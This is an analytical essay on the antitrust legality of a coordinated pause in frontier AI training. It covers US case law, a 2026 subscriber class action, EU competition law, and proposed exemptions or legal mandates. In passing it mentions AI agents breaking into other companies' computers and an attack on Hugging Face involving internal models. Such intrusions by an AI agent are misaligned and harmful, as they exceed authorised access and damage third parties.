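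Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down together with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each developer sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it isn't a halt, because the developers could fund the joint research and still train frontier models as fast as they can.

The federal National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures. Its definition of such ventures generally excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, as a halt on each developer's own training would. The law firm Holland & Knight says the Act offers only partial protection.

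### Would a court refuse to weigh?

If the first three premises hold, the conclusion follows under current law. Holland & Knight doubts that even a compelling safety justification could save an agreement a court had classified as a naked restraint.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that starts only after a failed test, because the harm from frontier AI could be catastrophic and most of the people at risk aren't parties to any sale. This fairly distinguishes it from the cases about oil, eggs and milk, where the companies mainly affected their own customers. But in *Socony-Vacuum* the Supreme Court left exceptions to Congress, and a lower court would find it easier to hold that a tied halt isn't a naked restraint than to create a new exception for dangerous products.

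An agreement to stop all frontier training for a fixed period would probably be illegal per se. A short pause on models that share a dangerous capability, as part of joint testing, has a reasonable chance of being judged under the rule of reason. The developers would still have to show some benefit to competition, and it isn't clear that safety would count as one.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The suit is a proposed class action on behalf of paying subscribers to those services nationwide.

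The plaintiffs claim that the companies agreed to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce", and that this reduces the value of a paid subscription. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

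The plaintiffs don't claim that AI is safe, either. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said it could "kill us all" if private agreements among powerful companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs and Amodei disagree less about the danger than about who may respond to it. In their complaint, the plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

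These plaintiffs have to prove there was an agreement, though a court can assume one when analysing a hypothetical halt. They rely mainly on the events of 12 September, when Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly backed Amodei's proposals within hours. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked for government support for a global effort.

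This looks like weak evidence of a cartel. The public replies, as reported, set no date, limit or method of checking. A company can agree with a rival's opinion without promising to act on it, and can support independent evaluators without slowing down. However, Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The plaintiffs could present this as a decision to go ahead together, but he may have meant only that OpenAI would improve its own safety practices.

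Later delays could help the plaintiffs, because similar cuts by several companies can support a claim that they agreed to make them. However, each company may have its own explanation. OpenAI, for example, paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face, before Amodei published his essay.

The plaintiffs also have to show an injury, which is difficult when the model they missed out on was never released. A subscriber who paid $20 a month received the service on offer. To recover damages, the plaintiffs would need evidence that, without the halt, a better model would have been released by a certain date and subscribers would have got it without paying correspondingly more.

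A recent ruling about Google shows how this can fail. Consumers claimed that Google's agreements to be the default search engine had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search options, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A California federal judge also dismissed ChatGPT users' antitrust claim that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, although Microsoft couldn't force the case into arbitration.

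A formal halt would give subscribers better evidence than the Google users had. Developers plan training runs and releases in advance, so their internal documents might identify the delayed model and its intended release date. The agreement would state the length of the delay, and the records developers kept to verify one another's compliance would show that they had carried it out. The subscribers would still have to estimate the monetary value of the improvement they missed.

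**What could it cost?** Suppose a court finds that a six-month halt made a subscription worth $2 a month less to each of 10 million subscribers. Their loss would be:

10 million × $2 × 6 months = $120 million

Federal antitrust law trebles this:

$120 million × 3 = $360 million

Each developer in the agreement could be liable for the whole amount. The total depends heavily on the $2 estimate, which rival experts would dispute. If the lost value were only 50 cents a month, the trebled award would be $90 million.

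Felstead thinks the prospect of such a case could deter developers even if they might eventually win. They could spend years in court and face more class actions. State attorneys general could also sue, whatever federal enforcers decided.

SpaceXAI tried to separate the claims against it and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Separating the claims matters because each subscriber in the example lost only $12, or $36 after trebling, and few people would bring an individual claim for that amount.

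*SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026) reported that the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case. As of early December, the court does not appear to have ruled on whether the four companies made an illegal agreement.

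## Can safety justify what distress could not?

The coal and oil companies that cooperated in the 1930s told the Supreme Court that they were trying to save their industries. AI developers who agreed to a joint halt would say that they were protecting everyone else. That sounds like a better reason, and the two kinds of agreement do differ in several ways:

| | Crisis cartel | Joint halt for safety |
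|---|---|---|
| State of demand | Too low to fill the plants | Growing |
| Who is harmed without the agreement | Owners, their workers and their lenders | Potentially anyone, including people who never use AI |
| Whether the parties gain from scarcity | Yes, higher prices usually help to pay for the plan | Disputed |
| Duration | Output limits for the slump, closures often for good | A fixed period, or until models pass safety tests |
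| What ends it | Capacity matches demand, or permission expires | A date, or a finding that training is safe |

The second row helps the developers most, because a crisis cartel mainly spares its own members' losses.

The last row is less helpful. An industry can tell from its order books when a slump is over, but nobody can set a date for a discovery that makes a model safe. A halt with a fixed end date may therefore end while the danger remains, and one that lasts until a solution is found could go on for years.

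### Would the developers gain?

A halt could leave developers better off even though they would give up sales of better models. Suppose two developers each plan to spend $6 billion on a training run, mainly to avoid losing customers to the other. If both cancel, each keeps the same customers and saves $6 billion without raising prices, but those customers never get the better models.

Critics on the left and right suspect something like this. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that slowing down would greatly benefit established companies, because newcomers would struggle with the cost of regulation. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

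The complaint about harm to newcomers fits regulation better than a voluntary halt, because if only the largest developers stop training, smaller ones get time to catch up. The developers also couldn't dispel suspicion by promising one another not to raise prices during the halt, because American courts also treat an agreement on maximum prices as price fixing.

### The engineers and the trial lawyers

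The Supreme Court considered public safety as a defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners, and that badly designed buildings and bridges would endanger the public.

The trial judge made no finding on whether the ban made anyone safer, and the Supreme Court held that he didn't need to. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective products. But he wrote that Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so a court couldn't ask whether competition was good or bad for a particular profession. He called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman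 Act", a passage that Felstead quotes in discussing an AI pause.

This is a serious problem for a joint halt because Stevens was explaining the rule of reason. Developers who tied their halt closely enough to joint testing might escape the per se rule, but they would still have to defend the halt by its effects on competition. The opinion leaves room for professional rules that help a market work, such as a ban on deceptive bids.

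*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) concerned about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly defended poor people in criminal court and stopped taking new cases. The city had been paying them $30 an hour for work in court and $20 for other work. Within about two weeks, it raised both rates to $35.

The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old rates had been too low and that the increase had improved the defence of poor people. It still condemned the boycott per se, as an agreement among competitors to withhold their services until they got a higher price. Stevens, who wrote this opinion too, compared the per se rule to a speed limit, which the police can enforce without proving that a particular driver would have hurt someone.

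The Court said that the social justifications made the boycott no less unlawful. Its reasoning didn't depend on the lawyers wanting more money for themselves, though the developers could point to that difference. The case also shows a risk in using a halt to press for legislation. The lawyers were free to lobby together for a law, as competitors are, but not to withhold their services together until they got it.

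The Court took the same view in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021). The colleges said their limits on payments to athletes served important social aims. The Court replied that it had regularly refused such requests for special treatment, and that the colleges could take their case to Congress.

### Does preventing a catastrophe help competition?

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, has a reply that avoids asking a court to put safety above competition. As Clubic, a French technology site, reports, he argues that agreements to prevent catastrophic risks increase output and promote competition. The argument can be set out in four steps:

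1. A catastrophe could destroy much of the economy, including the market for AI.
2. A joint halt would make a catastrophe less likely.
3. The halt would therefore raise expected output in the long run, even though it lowers output now.
4. Courts should count that increase as a benefit to competition.

This is the strongest defence of a halt under American law, because it measures the benefit in the same terms as the harm. It has some support in *United States v. Brown University* (1993). Several leading universities had agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it, and to decide together how much certain families could pay. They presented the agreement's social aim as an improvement to their product, and the Third Circuit told the trial judge to consider fully whether the agreement widened students' choices and improved the education on offer.

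The fourth step is the weakest. The engineers could have made a similar argument, since a city with collapsing bridges also produces less, yet the Supreme Court didn't ask how many bridges their ban would save. The argument is weaker still if developers expect a catastrophe because rivalry pushes them to train models faster than they can make them safe. They would then be claiming, as the engineers did, that competition is the danger.

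A catastrophe would also do most of its damage outside the market for AI models. In *United States v. Topco Associates* (1972), the Supreme Court wrote that if competition in one part of the economy must be sacrificed to increase it in another, Congress has to make that choice. A court that followed this could count the protection of AI services as a benefit of a halt, but not the protection of banks, farms and hospitals.

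Judges may be poorly placed to weigh safety against competition anyway. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of short expert opinions, one contributor writes that *Professional Engineers* arguably rules out offsetting competitive harm with other benefits. The contributor also fears that allowing it once would invite similar arguments for many other social and economic aims. Another points to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

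AI differs from engineering mostly in the scale of the danger, and the Court gave no sign that a large enough danger would change its answer. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, says developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because nobody will buy a dangerous product. The Court assumed roughly the same about engineers. That reasoning works best when the buyer is the person at risk. A company may be satisfied with a powerful model while someone else uses the same model to attack a hospital, and competition for customers does little to prevent that harm. Engineering also puts third parties at risk, since a bridge can fall on people who had no part in buying it.

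Lawrence also relies on the ancillary restraints doctrine, which can be used to defend a halt tied to joint testing but not a bare promise to stop. Clubic quotes John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, who thinks the developers left themselves few options by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed to write safety protocols together, with slower releases as a side effect.

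### Coal output and the climate

*Texas v. BlackRock*, a pending case, involves alleged cuts in coal output for the sake of the climate. In November 2024 eleven states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, asset managers that own shares in competing American coal producers. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, the states allege that the three agreed to use those shares to press the producers to mine less coal, and that coal prices rose as a result. Their evidence includes votes against coal company directors and membership of climate initiatives such as Climate Action 100+.

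The federal antitrust agencies, the FTC and DOJ, supported the states on several points of law in a *Statement of Interest* in May 2025. In a passage quoted by B2BLocal, the agencies argue that cutting carbon emissions is no more a defence here than it would be to price fixing among airlines. The FTC added in its announcement that public, industry-wide initiatives can break the law even if their members cite social concerns. This isn't only a Republican position, since Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, had also said that a social benefit wouldn't excuse an illegal deal.

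Judge Jeremy Kernodle let most of the claims proceed in August 2025. He counted the investors' "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" among the facts suggesting that they had agreed to act together. If AI developers all say that the danger obliges them to slow down, a plaintiff could likewise use their statements as evidence of an agreement, and the judge might still not treat the danger as a defence.

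Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million and denied breaking the law. It promised that for five years it would not urge any company to take a particular course to reduce carbon emissions, and would stay out of organisations that advocate specific targets for output or emissions.

BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case. In early November 2026 they won a ruling that narrowed it but let Iowa and Nebraska continue with claims on behalf of electricity consumers who live there (Jarvis, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*). A Democrat won the election for Texas attorney general the same week (Law360, *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*), so the office that leads the case will change parties, which may also affect the case.

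No court has decided whether the investors agreed to anything or whether a climate aim could justify such an agreement. The case is also an imperfect guide to a joint halt on AI training, because the defendants are shareholders rather than coal producers.

### Public aims in European law

European law once seemed more permissive. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice considered a Dutch bar association rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants. The rule restricted competition, since some clients wanted one firm to do both jobs. But the Court held that it could fall outside the ban on restrictive agreements because the association could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law.

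The Court applied the same approach to sport in *Meca-Medina* (2006), a challenge by two long-distance swimmers to anti-doping rules. Under this legitimate-objective doctrine, a restriction can fall outside Article 101 if it pursues a legitimate aim in the public interest, is inherent in pursuing that aim, and goes no further than necessary. Unlike an exemption, the doctrine doesn't require proof that customers are better off. Safety would clearly be a legitimate aim, so a carefully limited halt might have qualified.

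On 21 December 2023, in three judgments about sport (*European Superleague Company*, *International Skating Union* and *Royal Antwerp*), the Court held that the doctrine can't justify conduct harmful enough by its nature to be a restriction by object. Such an agreement can be lawful only if it meets the four conditions of Article 101(3). A month later the Court applied this to minimum fees that the Bulgarian bar had set for lawyers. Supporters said the fees protected the quality of legal services, much as the American engineers had said of their rule, but the Court treated the fees as price fixing and refused to consider the doctrine.

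An agreement among most frontier developers to stop all training would probably be a restriction by object. Article 101 expressly mentions limits on technical development, and under the Irish beef ruling the parties' good intentions are irrelevant to whether a restriction is by object. A short pause on models that had failed a particular test might not be a restriction by object, and its sponsors could then still invoke the *Wouters* doctrine. They would have to extend it, however, because *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina* involved bodies that regulated a profession or a sport, and a group of AI companies isn't obviously a body of that kind.

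### Five Dutch coal plants

The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, has considered whether the exemption covers an agreement to close plants for the public good. In 2013 the Dutch government, employers, unions and environmental groups negotiated a national energy agreement. Under it, electricity companies would jointly close five coal-fired power stations from the 1980s, which had about 10% of the country's generating capacity.

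In its informal assessment that September, the ACM compared what electricity users would pay with what they would gain. It expected the closures to raise electricity prices by an average of 0.9% from 2016 to 2021, because more expensive plants would have to run instead. That would cost users about €75 million a year. Lower emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and soot were worth about €30 million a year:

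€30 million − €75 million = −€45 million a year

Over the six years, users would have lost roughly €270 million. The ACM concluded that the agreement probably didn't qualify for an exemption, because users wouldn't receive a fair share of the benefits.

The closures would also have cut the plants' carbon dioxide emissions, but the ACM gave this no value. The EU limits total emissions from power stations and factories by issuing a fixed number of permits. If Dutch plants stopped using theirs, companies elsewhere could buy the permits and emit the same amount. The agreement would have reduced total emissions only if it had also cancelled permits.

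The result depended on how the ACM valued cleaner air. It used the cost of reducing the same pollution in other ways, but a calculation based on illness could have given a higher figure. The benefits would have had to be two and a half times as large for users to break even. The government later closed the same five plants by setting minimum efficiency standards, so the companies no longer needed an agreement.

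The European Commission had reached the opposite result in 1999, when it exempted an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. Buyers paid more for a machine but saved on electricity. The Commission also counted the benefit of less pollution and estimated that society would gain more than seven times the extra amount buyers paid. An agreement to withdraw products can therefore qualify for exemption in Europe, even if it covers almost a whole industry. In this case, however, buyers could recover much of the extra cost through lower electricity bills.

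### A halt under the four conditions

The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors have a chapter on sustainability agreements. They define sustainability broadly, with examples including pollution, human rights, resilient infrastructure and animal welfare. They don't mention catastrophic risks from AI, but their approach to public benefits would be a natural starting point for the developers.

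The guidelines accept cleaner production and better products as efficiency gains, and a safer model is arguably a better one. But stopping a training run improves safety only through what researchers learn, or what governments do, before training resumes. The developers would therefore have to show how they would use the time, for example by committing staff and computing power to a known problem.

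**A fair share for consumers.** Customers who go without better models because of a halt must, as a group, be at least fully compensated. Under the guidelines, benefits to society can count towards this if the people who receive them substantially overlap with the customers in the affected market. A halt fits this requirement well, because a catastrophe that threatened everyone would threaten all the customers too. But only the part of the benefit that reaches those customers counts.

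**Indispensability.** Developers have a plausible reason for acting together, since one that stops alone may lose customers without slowing the others much. They would still have to explain why a milder measure, such as longer tests before release or a pause limited to one dangerous capability, wouldn't work. The halt would also achieve little if developers outside the agreement trained equally dangerous models a few months later, just as companies elsewhere could have used the carbon permits that the Dutch plants no longer needed. Developers would therefore need enough of the industry to join, but each new member leaves less competition.

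**Some competition must remain.** During a halt, developers could still compete on prices, customer service and products built on existing models. Whether that is enough depends on how much they compete by training better models. A short halt would have some support in the guidelines, under which an agreement may eliminate competition for a limited time if this doesn't affect how competition develops afterwards, but a halt with no end date would have much less.

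The guidelines also treat shared sustainability standards as fairly safe under competition law if companies can choose whether to join and remain free to set higher standards for themselves. The standard must also either cover no more than 20% of the market or avoid both a significant increase in price and a significant reduction in quality. This could help developers who want a common safety test, but an agreement to stop training would be much harder to classify as a standard.

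### Putting a number on safety

The sponsors of a halt would need a version of the Dutch calculation. Let C be what the halt costs customers, L what customers would lose in a catastrophe, and d the amount by which the halt lowers the probability of one. Customers break even if:

d × L ≥ C

Suppose that 50 million Europeans subscribe to AI services, and a six-month halt makes a subscription worth €2 a month less to each of them:

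C = 50 million × €2 × 6 = €600 million

Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost the EU's 450 million people €90 trillion, or about five years of the EU's output. One person in nine is a subscriber, so L is €10 trillion. The halt breaks even if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe by:

€600 million ÷ €10 trillion = 0.00006, or 6 in 100,000

That looks like an easy target, but the result changes completely with the estimate of d:

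| Fall in the probability of a catastrophe | Expected benefit to subscribers | Compared with the €600 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | €10 billion | About 17 times as large |
| 1 in 100,000 | €100 million | One-sixth |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | €10 million | One-sixtieth |

Nobody has data that could settle which row is right. The ACM could measure the pollution from a power station and model the electricity market, but there are no AI industries that halted to compare with others that continued. Surveys of experts don't fill the gap, because experts are usually asked how likely a catastrophe is, whereas d is the difference a particular halt would make. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could consistently believe that a six-month halt would barely change it.

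The size of the loss is a smaller obstacle, because governments already put a money value on lives saved when they decide which road improvements to pay for. However, a large enough L can justify almost any restriction, no matter how small d is. If developers could win by describing a terrible enough outcome, the test would no longer separate a useful halt from an ordinary cartel defended on safety grounds. But an authority that insisted on the kind of evidence the ACM had for coal would also be guessing, because it would in practice treat the risk of a catastrophe as zero.

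The cost is uncertain too. A delayed model might have found a drug or repaired a security flaw, so €2 a month could be far too low. Any estimate would also come from companies with money at stake.

Developers might do better to rely on smaller harms that have already happened, such as AI agents breaking into other companies' computers. If a halt prevented 30 break-ins that would each have cost European subscribers €25 million, the benefit would be €750 million, enough to cover the assumed cost without counting an averted catastrophe. Incident records and tests could support such a figure. Developers would then have trouble showing that the halt is indispensable, because each can prevent many break-ins by properly isolating its own test systems, even if its rivals keep training.

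## What public authorities would have to do for a halt to be lawful

Developers who doubt that they could defend a halt in court could ask a government to protect it first. Officials can respond in several ways, ranked here from weakest to strongest under American law:

| Form of public involvement | Federal enforcers | States | Private plaintiffs | Foreign authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | Can sue | Can sue | Can sue | Can act |
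| Voluntary accord | Can sue | Can sue | Can sue | Can act |
| Agency guidance | Unlikely to sue over conduct it covers, but can withdraw it | Can sue | Can sue, though a judge may find it persuasive | Can act |
| Business review letter | Justice Department says it doesn't intend to sue over a specific plan, but can change its mind | Can sue | Can sue, though a judge may find it persuasive | Can act |
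| Federal exemption | Can't sue over conduct it covers | Can't sue under federal law, or under state law if Congress says so | Same as for states | Can act |
| Federal duty to stop | No agreement to challenge if each developer simply obeys | Same | Same | Same |

The biggest difference is between a review letter and an exemption, because subscribers can sue for triple damages and none of the measures listed above the exemption in the table would stop them.

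### Encouragement and the White House accord

Encouragement from officials gives no immunity. It did not protect the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*, though it helped reduce some of the fines in the steel beams case.

A signed accord is more formal but protects companies no better. On 29 September 2026, several technology companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, internal teams confirm the monitoring works, outside auditors check both, and a committee of independent directors makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, although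 President Trump called it "morally binding".

A president can't suspend the Sherman Act by endorsing an agreement, so the accord doesn't exempt the companies from it. A joint halt would also go well beyond the accord, in which the companies promised only to control their own models.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president a limited power of this kind. Companies can make voluntary agreements at the government's request and use them as a defence to antitrust claims. The Attorney General first has to find that a less restrictive agreement wouldn't work, and officials supervise the meetings. The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. The Act might not cover a halt, since Congress mainly wanted to secure supplies for national defence. The White House doesn't appear to have used it for the accord.

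The regular meetings could even create legal risk. European steelmakers also had an official reason to meet, and they went on to fix prices.

### Guidance and review letters

In December 2024, the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors. Andrew Ferguson, now chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), voted against the withdrawal. The agencies invited comments on possible new guidelines from 23 February to 24 April 2026, but don't appear to have issued any by early December. The AI guidance that the Justice Department published on 3 December is on a different subject. It tells prosecutors how to assess a company's compliance programme, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

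New guidelines might not help a halt much. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, worries that unclear rules deter useful cooperation. In *Joint Public Inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), he asked the agencies for safe harbours covering joint AI research and safety testing, but he would still leave naked agreements on output outside them.

The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity is another possible model. In it, they reassured companies that they could normally share technical information about attacks. Mondaq points out that the statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Rivals can learn a lot about a company's future products from its training schedule, but little from a description of a software flaw.

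A business review letter offers more certainty because it concerns a specific plan. Companies describe what they propose to do, and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Developers could submit a proposal for a short pause tied to joint testing and find out which terms worried the department, as the Dutch brick makers learned that they had to drop their quotas.

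Neither guidance nor a letter binds the states. The National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General* notes that state attorneys general can enforce antitrust law independently and have recently disagreed with federal officials over several large mergers. A state that thought the federal government was too friendly to AI companies could sue over a halt that the Justice Department had approved.

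### The argument over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government should mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them. In a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he said the government wouldn't have to take part but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver limited to conversations wouldn't necessarily protect a resulting agreement. Law360 reported that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

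OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. According to The Indian Express, he didn't think the three needed a waiver to discuss it. This contradicts Amodei less than it seems to, because companies can discuss how to test a model without agreeing to stop training one.

Officials from both parties were sceptical. Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the regulations could keep out new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion and said Trump would set the administration's policy. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety. He offered to meet any developer with a specific concern, and the department was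 considering new guidance.

Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said that existing laws already dealt with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make their products safe and that legitimate safety work needs no exemption.

Kanter is probably right that joint testing and sharing information on threats need no exemption. But this doesn't address Amodei's main worry, that a developer slowing down alone will fall behind. Officials who say safety work needs no exemption haven't shown that a joint halt could be lawful without one.

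Smaller companies had a different objection. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that a few companies with shared commercial interests shouldn't write the rules for AI "behind an antitrust waiver". This risk is greatest if the largest developers use their talks to choose a safety standard that suits their own models and lawmakers then impose it on everyone.

Most of the antitrust experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a law. For the same reason, guidance gives less assurance to a developer deciding whether to cancel a training run worth billions of dollars.

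Asking for a waiver has already had a legal downside. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the subscribers' complaint uses both Amodei's statement that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's reply that OpenAI needn't wait for one.

### Exemptions proposed in Congress

Congress was considering exemptions before the September debate. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would let AI companies share information about threats and coordinate their defences. Its supporters include Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American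 AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). The announcement emphasises Chinese espionage and doesn't mention delays in training.

A House proposal from June went further. Latta (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would protect companies that coordinate to reduce certain risks by "delaying or otherwise limiting" the training or release of AI. It would work like this:

1. The companies identify a risk on the amendment's list, such as AI that helps to build weapons or that people can't control.
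2. They send written notice to the Attorney General and the FTC, explaining the risk and the limits they propose.
3. They can then go ahead without waiting for approval.
4. If someone sues, the companies have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the risk.
5. The Attorney General or the FTC can ask a court to stop them if they act in bad faith or are unreasonably anticompetitive.

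This protects developers less than it appears to. They would have to prove their defence in court, so they might litigate for years before learning whether the exemption covered them. They could also lose their immunity if the Attorney General or the FTC decided they had acted in bad faith, and the amendment doesn't make clear whether they would then be liable for what they had already done.

The wording leaves another gap. The amendment protects companies that exchange "information or assistance" to coordinate a delay, but it doesn't expressly protect the delay itself. The required notice suggests that the drafters meant to cover both, but a plaintiff would argue that they didn't.

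A smaller change would be to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, whose protections generally exclude limits on output. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests letting the Act cover limits that are demonstrably linked to reducing a risk, under a public process with time limits and reviews. Courts would still apply the rule of reason, but plaintiffs could recover only their actual losses. In the earlier example of a six-month halt, the developers would risk $120 million in damages instead of $360 million.

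None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would normally need four Republican votes to end a filibuster in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

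### A legal duty to stop

Congress could instead order developers to stop training, or authorize an agency to issue that order. Each company would then be obeying the law, so it wouldn't need an agreement with its rivals. The order would also cover companies that had refused to join a voluntary halt.

Amodei moved in this direction in his second essay, proposing that government agencies or licensed testers examine advanced models, and that the government be able to block training when a model's capabilities pass certain limits and safety has not kept pace. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he welcomed the White House accord but warned that a single company abandoning its promises could endanger the public.

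He still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would provide ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but Tam notes in *United States* that none has become law.

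Congress would have to set a reasonably clear standard for when an agency could order a halt. The Supreme Court struck down the NIRA codes partly because the President had almost no standard for approving them. Developers would also have to avoid adding their own terms to the order. For example, the order wouldn't protect a private agreement on who would restart first.

### If a state acts alone

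California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut have passed laws on frontier AI that impose duties such as publishing safety plans, reporting incidents and paying for audits, but none of these duties requires a halt.

A US state that wanted to permit a halt could try to use the antitrust immunity from *Parker v. Brown*. That immunity requires the state to actively supervise the agreement, so an office that merely filed the developers' notices wouldn't be enough. The state would need people who could judge whether a model was dangerous, and the power to shorten or cancel the halt if the model wasn't.

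State action immunity applies only to federal antitrust law, so customers in other states might still sue under their own states' laws. California would also have trouble ordering a company based in Texas to stop training in a Texas data centre.

California could instead ban the sale within the state of models trained in breach of its rules. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though almost all the pork came from other states. A company that wanted Californian customers might follow a similar rule on AI training everywhere. But a sales ban would do little about models that developers only used internally, like most of the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

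### Permission in Europe

A single European country can't authorise a halt that breaches Article 101. The Court of Justice explained why in *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003). In 1923, Italy had set up CIF, a consortium of match manufacturers, and given it control of the national market. The state fixed the price, and a committee made up mostly of the manufacturers' representatives set each manufacturer's share of production. The Italian competition authority investigated after a German manufacturer complained that it was having trouble selling matches in Italy.

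The Court held that the authority had to set aside any national law that conflicted with the EU's competition rules. Whether it could punish the producers depended on what the law had told them to do:

- **If the law required the conduct**, the authority couldn't fine producers for what they had done before its decision became final. It could fine them if they continued afterwards.
- **If the law only encouraged the conduct or made it easier**, the authority could fine them for the past too, though it had to consider the law's influence when setting the fine.

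If France passed a law allowing AI developers to agree on a halt, they could still be liable from the first day, because the law would not have required them to agree. A law ordering each developer to stop would avoid this liability, as long as officials made the decision themselves. France would repeat Italy's mistake if it let the developers decide how much each could train.

The European Commission could offer better protection by declaring, under Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, that the agreement doesn't breach Article 101. It can do this when the EU's public interest requires it. National courts and competition authorities couldn't then contradict the decision, so customers would find it very hard to win damages under Article 101.

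Developers can't demand such a decision, because the Commission acts on its own initiative. The Commission also can't waive the law, so it would have to find either that the halt didn't restrict competition or that it met all four conditions for an exemption. The EU courts could overturn that finding. The Commission could still resolve much of the uncertainty about how public safety fits those conditions. A halt would be the kind of new and important agreement the EU created this power to address.

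An American exemption wouldn't bind the Commission. The Commission fined American wood pulp exporters for coordinating prices in Europe even though American law exempted them. In 1988 the Court of Justice found no conflict between American and European rules, because American law allowed export cartels but didn't require them.

American courts draw a similar distinction. In 2021 an appeals court dismissed a price-fixing case against Chinese vitamin C exporters because it found that Chinese law had required them to fix prices. A government therefore protects its companies better abroad by ordering a halt than by permitting one.

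### Questions for anyone drafting an exemption

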